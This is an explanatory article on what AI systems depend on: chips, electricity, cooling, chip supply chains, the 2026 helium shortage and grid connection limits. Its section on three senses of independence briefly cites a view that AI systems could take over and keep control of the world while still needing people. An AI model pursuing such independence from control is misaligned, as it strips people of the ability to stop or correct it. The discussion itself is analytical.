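# How AI systems depend on chips, power, data and people, and what this means for their independence

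## What does an AI system need in order to run?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot is a computer program, but an ordinary computer cannot run the largest ones. They run on specialised chips in data centres, which use electricity and give off heat around the clock. Companies train these systems largely on text, pictures and other material that people made, and people build, supply and repair the machines. Some writers on AI see these dependencies as a lasting limit on what AI could do alone, while others expect the limit to weaken as machines take over more of the work.

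### From the question to the answer

A user's question to a chatbot travels from a phone or laptop over the public internet to the edge of the chatbot company's own network. For Gemini, Google's assistant, the data centre's internal network then carries the question to an "AI computer", which consists of one host tray and one or more accelerator trays (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The host tray contains a conventional processor and memory. The accelerator trays contain AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the large matrix calculations of AI. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

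An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers questions. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can copy it like any other file. To answer a question, the chips convert it into numbers and combine these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. This process is called inference.

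A model processes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Inference begins with prefill, in which the chips process all the tokens of the question together and produce the first token of the answer. They then produce the rest one at a time in the decode phase, because each token depends on those before it. The chips load the model's weights again for each of these tokens, as *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) explains. Many large models reduce the work by using only some of their weights for each token, though the full set must still be available to the chips.

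This repeated loading makes the speed of memory as important as the speed of calculation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, gives the limit as a formula:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak rate of calculation, B is the rate at which data reaches it from memory, and I is the number of calculations it performs on each unit of data. When a chip decodes for a single user, I is very low because the chip must fetch each weight again for every token. B × I is then far below P, and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. For this reason, AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed right beside the processor. Operators also process many users' questions in one batch, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

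Batches cannot grow without limit, because each conversation needs its own working memory. This "key-value cache" stores intermediate results for every token so far and, unlike the model's weights, is not shared between requests (*FlashAccel*, 2026). The same paper gives the example of Qwen3-32B, a model of modest size with about 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up 64 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100 chip, leaving room for fewer than eight requests at a time. In long conversations the cache can grow larger than the weights. Operators therefore spread bigger models over several chips.

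The simplest way to serve more users is to load the same weights onto more machines. A chatbot that seems like a single system to its users therefore runs as many identical copies. Each copy handles its requests independently, so a broken machine interrupts only the conversations running on it.

### Electricity in, heat out

Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips took 0.14 watt-hours and the host's processor and memory took 0.06. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in demand and for breakdowns elsewhere, took another 0.02. Cooling and losses in power conversion together took the remaining 0.02. The figure leaves out training, the user's own device and the public internet. Because it is a median, it also doesn't show that prompts with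 high token counts use disproportionately more.

Each question uses little electricity, but the equipment processes a great many questions in a small space. According to *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), one AI chip draws about 700 watts, a server with eight chips draws 5.6 kilowatts, and a cabinet, or rack, of eight servers draws about 45 kilowatts before networking and cooling. Ten years earlier, a densely filled rack seldom exceeded 6 kilowatts. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak power demand as 65 households.

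Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building as fast as it is produced. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), fans alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, so operators pipe liquid to the chips. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the chip company Nvidia describes a system in which coolant circulates through the servers in a closed loop and large radiator coils release the heat outdoors. Other sites evaporate water in cooling towers, so two data centres doing identical work can consume very different amounts of water. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) argues for this reason against estimates that treat water use as a property of the AI model.

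Besides servers and cooling, the building contains storage systems, network switches, batteries that take over when the grid fails, generators that relieve the batteries, and lighting and offices for the staff on site, according to the agency's overview *Energy demand from AI*. Software can do some of the monitoring. For instance, a rise in coolant temperature may indicate a blocked pipe, and a sudden drop in power may indicate a failed pump. A person must still clear the pipe or replace the pump.

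The staff depend on other firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places the designers and makers of chips and of chip-making machines near the start of the chain. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing capacity, and data firms supply training material, some of it from paid human workers. Model developers use both the capacity and the data. When an AI chip wears out, its replacement therefore comes from specialised factories (fabs) that the data centre's owner usually does not run.

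### Why training needs more hardware than inference

Training starts with nearly random weights. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and calculate how a small change in each weight would reduce the error. They make these changes and repeat the process over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on narrower material, such as example answers written by people or tasks whose results a computer can check.

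A common rule of thumb shows the difference in scale. Producing or reading one token takes about two calculations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training on one token takes about six, because working out the corrections costs roughly twice as much as making the prediction. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text:

- calculations for training ≈ 6 × N × D
- calculations for an answer of T tokens ≈ 2 × N × T

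Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Generating a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴, so training the model takes as many calculations as generating about 60 billion answers.

No single machine could finish that in a useful time, so developers run thousands of AI chips as one system. Each chip does a share of the work and exchanges results with the others before the next round, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. The chips need extremely fast connections, which makes a training run hard to move once it has begun. Inference does not need so many connected chips. A single eight-chip server has enough memory for the weights of the imaginary model above, and the model's owner can run more copies wherever there is power and a network connection.

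Cruzes notes that inference often accounts for most of the energy and water that AI consumes. A training run ends, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. For independence, however, what matters is how much each copy needs, and a few machines can keep one copy of a leading model running even though creating the model takes an industrial site.

### What stops first

Losing some supplies would affect an AI system much sooner than losing others. The table assumes that one supply stops everywhere while the others continue. The times for repair and new chips are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

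| Supply that stops | When the effect appears | What happens | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, unless backup power works | Chips stop; stored weights survive | Batteries, generators and their fuel |
| Cooling and repair | Cooling: seconds to minutes. Repair: weeks to months | Machines slow down or shut off; faults accumulate | Pumps on backup power; spare machines |
| New chips | Years | Capacity stops growing, then shrinks as chips fail | Spare chips; more efficient software |
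| New data | Mainly when developers train the next model | Current models still run, but their knowledge ages | Older data, synthetic (machine-made) data, web search |

Two failures at Google's cloud business in 2026 illustrate the top half of the table. Both affected general computing services, which rely on the same kinds of electrical and cooling equipment as AI. In July the voltage supplied to a data centre in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds, and a protective breaker on the utility's side then opened. Some services were down for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to the incident report from Google Cloud (2026). Temperatures climbed once the cooling equipment lost power, and Google switched off servers, storage and network equipment to protect them, according to w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud's Netherlands zone* (2026).

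In the London failure on 20 October, the site's backup generators never started. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*, describes what happened, based on Google's investigation. The site normally has two independent power feeds. One was off for repair, behind an open circuit breaker, when an underground cable on the other failed. The generators should have started automatically, but both the main control unit and its backup registered a healthy supply. They still measured voltage on the feed under repair, on the far side of the open breaker, and their programming did not account for the breaker's position. The batteries ran out at 07:00.

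Power returned at 08:20, but it took until 13:08 for 99.5% of the virtual machines to be ready for use, mainly because storage systems had to recover from the abrupt stop. The outage disrupted British banks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Power Outage Hits Google Cloud Services, Disrupting UK Banks* (2026). Google's status page, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), advised customers to move their work to another location if they could. Copies elsewhere reduce the impact of a local failure, but in this case the extra load overwhelmed some neighbouring zones.

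Denser equipment leaves less time to react when the power fails. The engineer James Wild, in *why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, warns that machines can slow down or shut off within seconds of a power failure if the cooling pumps have no backup power and the site stores no cold water or other thermal reserve. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, notes that liquid cooling can shorten how long a site can run on its batteries.

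A running AI system does not immediately depend on the inputs in the lower half of the table. If chip production halted, chips already in servers would keep working, so the number of machines would first stop growing and only later fall. The need for training data is even less immediate, because a finished model can keep answering questions without any more of it. The model can also work with recent information if a search tool adds it to the prompt.

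### Three senses of independence

People who call an AI system "autonomous" or "independent" may mean any of three things. Autonomy of action means that the system can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Independence from control means that no person or institution can in practice stop or change the system. Self-sufficiency means that AI systems and their machines can survive and make more copies without human labour. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone for self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, asking whether AI systems could carry on if every human suddenly died.

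Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, the job of rewriting an old accounting program. Over a weekend, the agent reads the code, writes a new version, tests it and corrects the errors without human intervention, so it has autonomy of action. But it isn't independent from control, because while it worked, the manager could have cancelled the job, the cloud company could have closed the account, or the developer could have withdrawn the model. It also isn't self-sufficient, because it runs on machines that technicians repair and on electricity from a grid that other people maintain.

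The other two properties, self-sufficiency and independence from human control, can also exist separately. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control of the world while still needing people for important physical tasks. Such systems would be independent of human control but not self-sufficient. It is also conceivable that robots could run every mine, chip factory and power station that AI needs while people kept a working switch that could turn it all off.

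## How are AI chips made, and where can the supply fail?

AI companies need a steady supply of new chips to add capacity and to replace those that fail. Turning a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, into finished chips can take up to six months and involves hundreds of steps, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines for chip factories. The table lists the main stages for an AI chip. At three of them, nearly everything comes from one company. The times for design, machine delivery and server assembly are rough estimates.

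| Stage | Main suppliers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Several years |
| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML | A year or more from order to delivery |
| Processing of the most advanced wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | Several months |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several months, alongside the processor |
| Advanced packaging and testing | TSMC | About eight weeks |
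| Server assembly | Many firms, several of them Taiwanese | Weeks |

### From design to server

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, lead the design of AI chips, but other firms manufacture them. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's design team. A design is a plan for placing billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, and engineers fit it to one factory's process. To move it to another factory, they would have to redo much of the layout and test the result. Customers are also slow to change designers, because they have written software for the chips they already own. Even so, design has more competition than most later stages, and Google and Amazon both entered it from outside the chip industry.

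The fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, develop the pattern and etch away the excess material. They may also fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. They then strip off the coating and begin the next layer. The projection step, lithography, determines how small the transistors can be. ASML gives the limit as a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

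smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the lenses or mirrors gather it, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. The best of the older "deep ultraviolet" machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. With a k₁ of 0.3 and typical optics, the formula gives features of about 43 nanometres for deep ultraviolet and 12 for EUV. A fab without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

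ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. It sold 48 of them in 2025 and 44 the year before, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the revenue from EUV systems at €11.6 billion, or about €242 million per machine. This average includes four newer, more expensive machines. The latest standard model prints up to 220 wafers an hour.

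A competitor to ASML would need a supply chain as well as a machine. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and some have no substitute, including Carl Zeiss SMT, its only supplier of optics. An essay on longform.social quotes ASML's warning that it "would be materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain or expand its capacity.

A halt at ASML would nevertheless take time to affect the supply of chips. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so fabs could keep printing wafers with the machines they have, but they would gradually have trouble maintaining them. ASML's customers paid it €8.2 billion for service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue.

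The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) processes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers. These belong to generations with names such as "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre", which don't refer to the actual size of any part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer costs around $20,000, and one wafer can yield dozens of usable AI processors.

TSMC's rivals, chiefly Samsung and Intel, can buy the same machines from ASML, but they have found it harder to match TSMC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Engineers raise a fab's yield over years by tracing defects to their causes among hundreds of manufacturing steps, and a new fab also takes years to build. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a South Korean competitor aimed to catch up within ten years and had set the same goal 20 years earlier (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting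 supply*, 2026). Wei has an interest in portraying rivals as far behind, but TSMC's market share supports that view.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The stacks must be ready before packaging begins, at least eight weeks before the finished AI chip is sold. A new supplier would need an advanced memory fab and a reliable way to stack memory chips. It would also have to pass the AI chip designers' tests, which they repeat for each new generation of memory.

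In advanced packaging, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and memory. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Mistakes are expensive because a failed attempt can ruin both the processor and the memory, so customers take a large risk if they try a less experienced packaging firm.

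Finally, companies such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Asustek mount the chips on circuit boards and build them into servers. A customer can move orders between these firms much more easily than between fabs, but a shortage of optical components or circuit boards can still hold up finished products even when there is enough silicon. Both were limiting Broadcom's supply in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

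### The bottleneck in 2025

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI tried to find out which was scarcest in 2025 by estimating the share of the world's supply of each that the four American designers used.

TSMC publishes its revenue from each generation of wafers but not how many wafers it sold, so the researchers divided that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Dividing by TSMC's 90% share of production gives about 445,000 worldwide. For packaging, the researchers took analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. They measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimate that the world market grew from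 $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

On the demand side, they used the designers' revenue to estimate how many AI chips were sold, then added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. They multiplied these numbers by the wafer area, memory and packaging that each type of chip requires, allowing for defective units. They also dated each stage of production the appropriate number of weeks before the sale, since a chip sold in summer may have been packaged in spring. Because many of these values are uncertain, they ran the calculation repeatedly with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reported the median.

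The four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. Makers of phones, personal computers and network equipment bought most of the rest, so an AI chip designer who needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for some of them. Even if AI's share had doubled, about three quarters of the wafers would still have gone to other uses. Packaging and HBM had almost no other buyers to outbid, so the designers had to wait for TSMC and the memory makers to build more capacity. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

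All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). AI companies' large share of HBM purchases would not prove a shortage by itself, because almost all HBM goes into AI chips, and these companies would buy most of it even if the factories were half idle.

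Epoch AI's figures also rely on a lot of inference, because the designers do not disclose how many chips of each type they sell, how many fail in production or exactly what they hold in stock. Epoch AI left out Google's and Amazon's stocks, which probably understates those companies' consumption. Such errors could shift each share by several percentage points, but they could hardly close the gap between 90% and 12%.

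Quarterly estimates show that the bottleneck moved from packaging to HBM. Packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 by the end of 2025. The designers' share settled at roughly 80 to 85%, somewhat below the figure in the annual study. Meanwhile, HBM became scarcer because each new AI chip used more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

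Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the processor stayed at 13 or 14%. The four designers' total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. The rise in memory's share is clear if only the cost of memory is uncertain, with estimates of 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end. If every component's cost is off in the least favourable direction, the ranges for the two dates overlap. Even a definite rise in cost share would not by itself show that memory was scarce, since designers were also putting more of it into each chip.

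### Wafers run short as well

In 2025, AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, but this became harder in 2026. Wei said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" and called the year's growth "insane". By September, TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, newer 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple had the largest claims on them.

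One reason is that AI chips are moving to newer production lines. Many AI chips in 2025 used the 5-nanometre family of processes, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3-nanometre wafers, as do many phone and computer processors. Epoch AI had warned in May that AI would take a larger share of 3-nanometre capacity and that wafer supply would become a more serious limit over the next few years. It expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through 2027.

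Making more wafers requires more fabs, and more fabs require more machines. TSMC could not get enough equipment for advanced chips in 2026, and the equipment makers blamed shortages of parts from their own suppliers. ASML had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines that year. In July, ASML (2026) announced plans to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and between 105 and 110 in 2028. Installing a machine and bringing the rest of a production line up to speed takes further time.

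TSMC also announced another $100 billion for its American operations in July, bringing the total to $265 billion, and its plans for the Arizona site now include 12 chip and packaging facilities. EconoTimes reports that supplies of wafers and packaging should still be tight through 2027 and 2028. Wei was more hopeful about the supply chain as a whole, and expected supply and demand to balance eventually, partly because computer makers would use less memory.

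Buyers of ordinary electronics are already paying for the shortage. The companies that make HBM also make the standard memory in phones and computers, and switching a production line to HBM reduces its output of standard memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. It forecasts that shipments of phones and of PCs will each fall by about 14% that year, and again in 2027. The effect is largest for cheap phones. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

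These forecasts show how AI companies can get around a bottleneck for a while. Their orders give memory makers a reason to switch production from phone memory to HBM, which has hardly any other users they could take supply from. AI chip output can therefore grow faster than the memory industry as a whole, until there is little ordinary memory production left to convert or phone makers match the AI companies' prices.

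### A third of the helium disappears

The shortages of 2025 and 2026 came from rising demand, but the war between Iran, Israel and the United States suddenly cut off a material that chip factories cannot do without.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during processing, to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive chemicals to the wafer. Other gases do these jobs poorly or cost far more. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. On 28 February 2026, Iranian strikes hit the industrial site where Qatar extracts helium, and QatarEnergy stopped production there two days later. The effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz to Western shipping also blocked the export route. Helium prices rose by 40 to 100%.

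Alarm was reasonable in March. Liquid helium slowly warms and escapes from its containers, so suppliers usually have to deliver it within 45 days. One consultant estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' worth, and another called it "highly unlikely" that Qatar would resume even part of its production within that time. South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, got 64.7% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan was even more exposed. Nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports, which include helium, came from Qatar that year, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

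In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (31 March 2026), G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights disagreed with the warnings. He examined nine earlier disasters in the chip industry, one of which had destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. Chip sales in the 12 months after each disaster were on average slightly above their five-year trend. Hutcheson accepted that the difference could be noise, but none of the disasters had caused sales to collapse. The comparison covers chips as a whole, so it could miss a severe shortage of one kind of chip.

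The prediction held up for the first ten weeks of the crisis, with no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production, as Hutcheson reports in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*. TSMC had several suppliers and large stocks, and it recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. Intel and Micron get most of their helium from the United States, the world's largest producer. GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, expected the extra expense to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point per quarter.

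The disruption lasted far longer than those ten weeks, and other governments made it worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own supply. China temporarily banned exports on 10 July, a sign that it did not expect a quick recovery in the Middle East, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026). By mid-July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). In October, Europe was struggling to secure its share (Euronews, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*, 2026).

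Also in October, the US Department of Energy put helium on its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. A department official called the gas a potential "single point of failure", according to St. John (2026) in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. The United States once kept a national helium stockpile, but it finished selling the stockpile system to a gas company in 2024.

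About 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had three helium suppliers, one of which was restricting deliveries. The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting down a plant. This is weaker evidence than Hutcheson's sales figures, because a fab could cut production somewhat without announcing it. But it suggests that the industry got through more than eight months without the stoppages that many had expected within weeks.

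The helium crisis is encouraging evidence about materials with several sources, but it offers little reassurance about production steps that depend on one company. When helium runs short, suppliers tend to serve chipmakers first and reduce deliveries to other industries. Chipmakers could also recycle the gas, and two thirds of the world's production lay outside Qatar. None of this would help if an earthquake or a war stopped TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. No other company has enough advanced wafer or packaging capacity to take over the work, and a stock of finished chips would only delay the shortage.

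### China's attempt to replace the supply chain

China is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can replace those steps. Export controls keep EUV machines and Nvidia's best chips out of the country. Chinese companies were also major buyers of foreign HBM in 2024, and in December alone Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion. New American rules then effectively ended their access to it.

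Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Chinese fabs don't have EUV machines, so they print the finest layers with deep ultraviolet machines and repeated exposures, which slows production and makes defects more likely. The supply chain is still partly foreign, because ASML sells older types of machine in China. Its business there was stronger in 2025 than it had expected.

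The results are modest in quantity so far. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy. Both countries have many other data centres, so comparing these two does not measure the national gap, but it shows how hard it is to assemble one very large system from Chinese chips.

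The substitutes already work for everyday use. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Running a trained model for users, called inference, needs far fewer connected chips than a large training run. Operators can make up for slower chips by installing more of them and powering them with China's abundant electricity. But this is limited by how many chips Huawei can supply, and its output remains well below Nvidia's.

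## How much electricity does AI need, and what limits the supply?

The world has enough electricity for AI, but it is hard to deliver a very large, steady supply to one site at short notice. In many places, a company can finish a data centre years before the grid operator can connect it.

### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount it uses over a period. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. Grid companies have to plan for both, because cables and power stations must be large enough for the highest power that customers draw at once, while the fuel bill depends on the energy. Data centres' power is usually given in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). A constant demand of one gigawatt adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 trillion watt-hours,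 over a year.

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). This includes many sites that mostly store files or host websites. Sites built mainly for AI used about 150 TWh. Their consumption grew by 50% that year, compared with 17% for all data centres and 3% for electricity demand as a whole.

In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand, and that AI-focused sites would triple their consumption. Its November projection, based on governments' stated policies, is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

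A doubling in five years means average growth of about 14% a year, and a tripling means about 25%. Both rates are below those of 2025, although investment is still rising. The IEA expects shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections to slow construction. It bases its projection on the number of servers that manufacturers are likely to ship, so the projection reflects what companies can build, which may be less than they want. The highest published estimate of the total for 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest, according to Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025).

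Colossus 2 in Tennessee gives an idea of how much one site can use. Its computing hardware can draw about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If it did so all year, the calculation would be:

946 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 million megawatt-hours = 8.3 TWh

That figure excludes cooling and is 1.7% of the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025. For a site like this, Epoch AI usually adds as much as 40% for cooling and losses at peak demand, which would bring the total power to about 1,320 megawatts. But data centres seldom run at full power. The Electric Power Research Institute found that the large ones it examined averaged 75% of their grid capacity over a year. At that rate, Colossus 2's computers would use about 6 TWh a year.

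The 946 megawatts is an estimate, based on evidence such as satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its November ranking lists Colossus 2 second, behind the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, which it puts at about 1,037 megawatts. The difference between the two is well within that margin of error. Larger sites are coming. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, for example, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

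### Each task uses less, but the total rises

A short text prompt uses little energy, and the amount has been falling quickly. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's main report on the subject, cites Google's figure of a 33-fold reduction in the year to May 2025. The computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and the best chips do 30 to 40% more work per watt each year. Even if people sent AI models 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, and each used 1 watt-hour, which is a high estimate, the total would be about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

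Other tasks need far more. Spencer and Singh estimate that the chips use about 0.05 watt-hours when a medium-sized model writes a short text. When an agent built on the same model reasons at length and calls the model four to six times, they use about 50. Agents vary so much that this is only a rough guide, but a small change in the mix of tasks could clearly outweigh a large gain in efficiency. Suppose one short text in a hundred gives way to an agent task of this kind. The average per task becomes:

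0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 0.55 watt-hours

This is 11 times the original 0.05. The IEA estimates that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so the increase would cancel about a year of efficiency gains.

Efficiency can also increase total electricity use by making AI cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. The main AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and five times the revenue.

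People have only so much time to read chatbots' answers, which puts some limit on how much electricity chatbots need. The electricity that data centres use today could already generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). Agents, however, can keep working when nobody is reading their output. It is unclear how much of the planned capacity will go to agents, because the companies that publish their energy use per prompt have not said how they will divide that capacity between agents, training, video and other work.

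### From the power station to the data centre

Electricity leaves a power station through a transformer, which raises the voltage so that it can travel long distances with small losses. More transformers lower the voltage again near the data centre. A shortage at any point on this route can delay a new site, and most of the waits are longer than the time it takes to build the data centre itself. Spencer and Singh give these figures:

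| Item | Typical time | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years | (for comparison) |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | Skilled workers and special steel are scarce |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Manufacturers have full order books |
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Long queues, technical studies and grid upgrades |

World electricity generation is growing fast enough to supply data centres many times over. The IEA expects output from solar panels alone to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, more than all data centres used in 2025. But developers prefer to build near cities, fast network connections and existing sites, so their demand is concentrated. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. The IEA examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States and found that 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000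 people. Many of these sites will eventually need much more power than the nearby city does.

Requests for power have grown far beyond what some grids can deliver. In the Canadian province of Alberta, requests from data centres totalled 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 gigawatts. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, about 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. In Texas, where record demand is 85 gigawatts, the queue of large customers, most of them data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026.

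These queues overstate how much electricity will be needed, because developers often apply in several places for the same project, and some apply before they have customers or money. The operator of the grid that covers Virginia lowered its forecast of peak demand for 2026 but raised its forecasts for later years. If grid companies build for every request, other customers may pay for equipment that nobody uses, but waiting for certainty delays real projects.

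**Gas turbines.** Many utilities want gas-fired plants because these can run at any hour, and turbine orders in 2025 were the second-highest on record. AI was only part of the reason. Customers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the orders, mostly for other uses, and only about 10% of the American orders were for turbines that will directly power data centres. Together, the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. They are expanding cautiously because demand was weak for a long time. Siemens Energy plans to go from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to 30 by the end of the decade without enlarging its factories. Higher turbine prices and the rush to build led to a threefold increase in American investment in gas power in 2025, as Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power*.

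Electrical transformers are hard to make quickly because they require trained workers and a special type of steel. A data centre also needs permission to connect to the grid. The grid operator must first study whether the local network can safely carry the extra load and which lines or substations it would have to upgrade. Every new application adds to this work, including those for speculative projects. Some operators now ask for larger deposits, set deadlines or give priority to projects that are ready to build.

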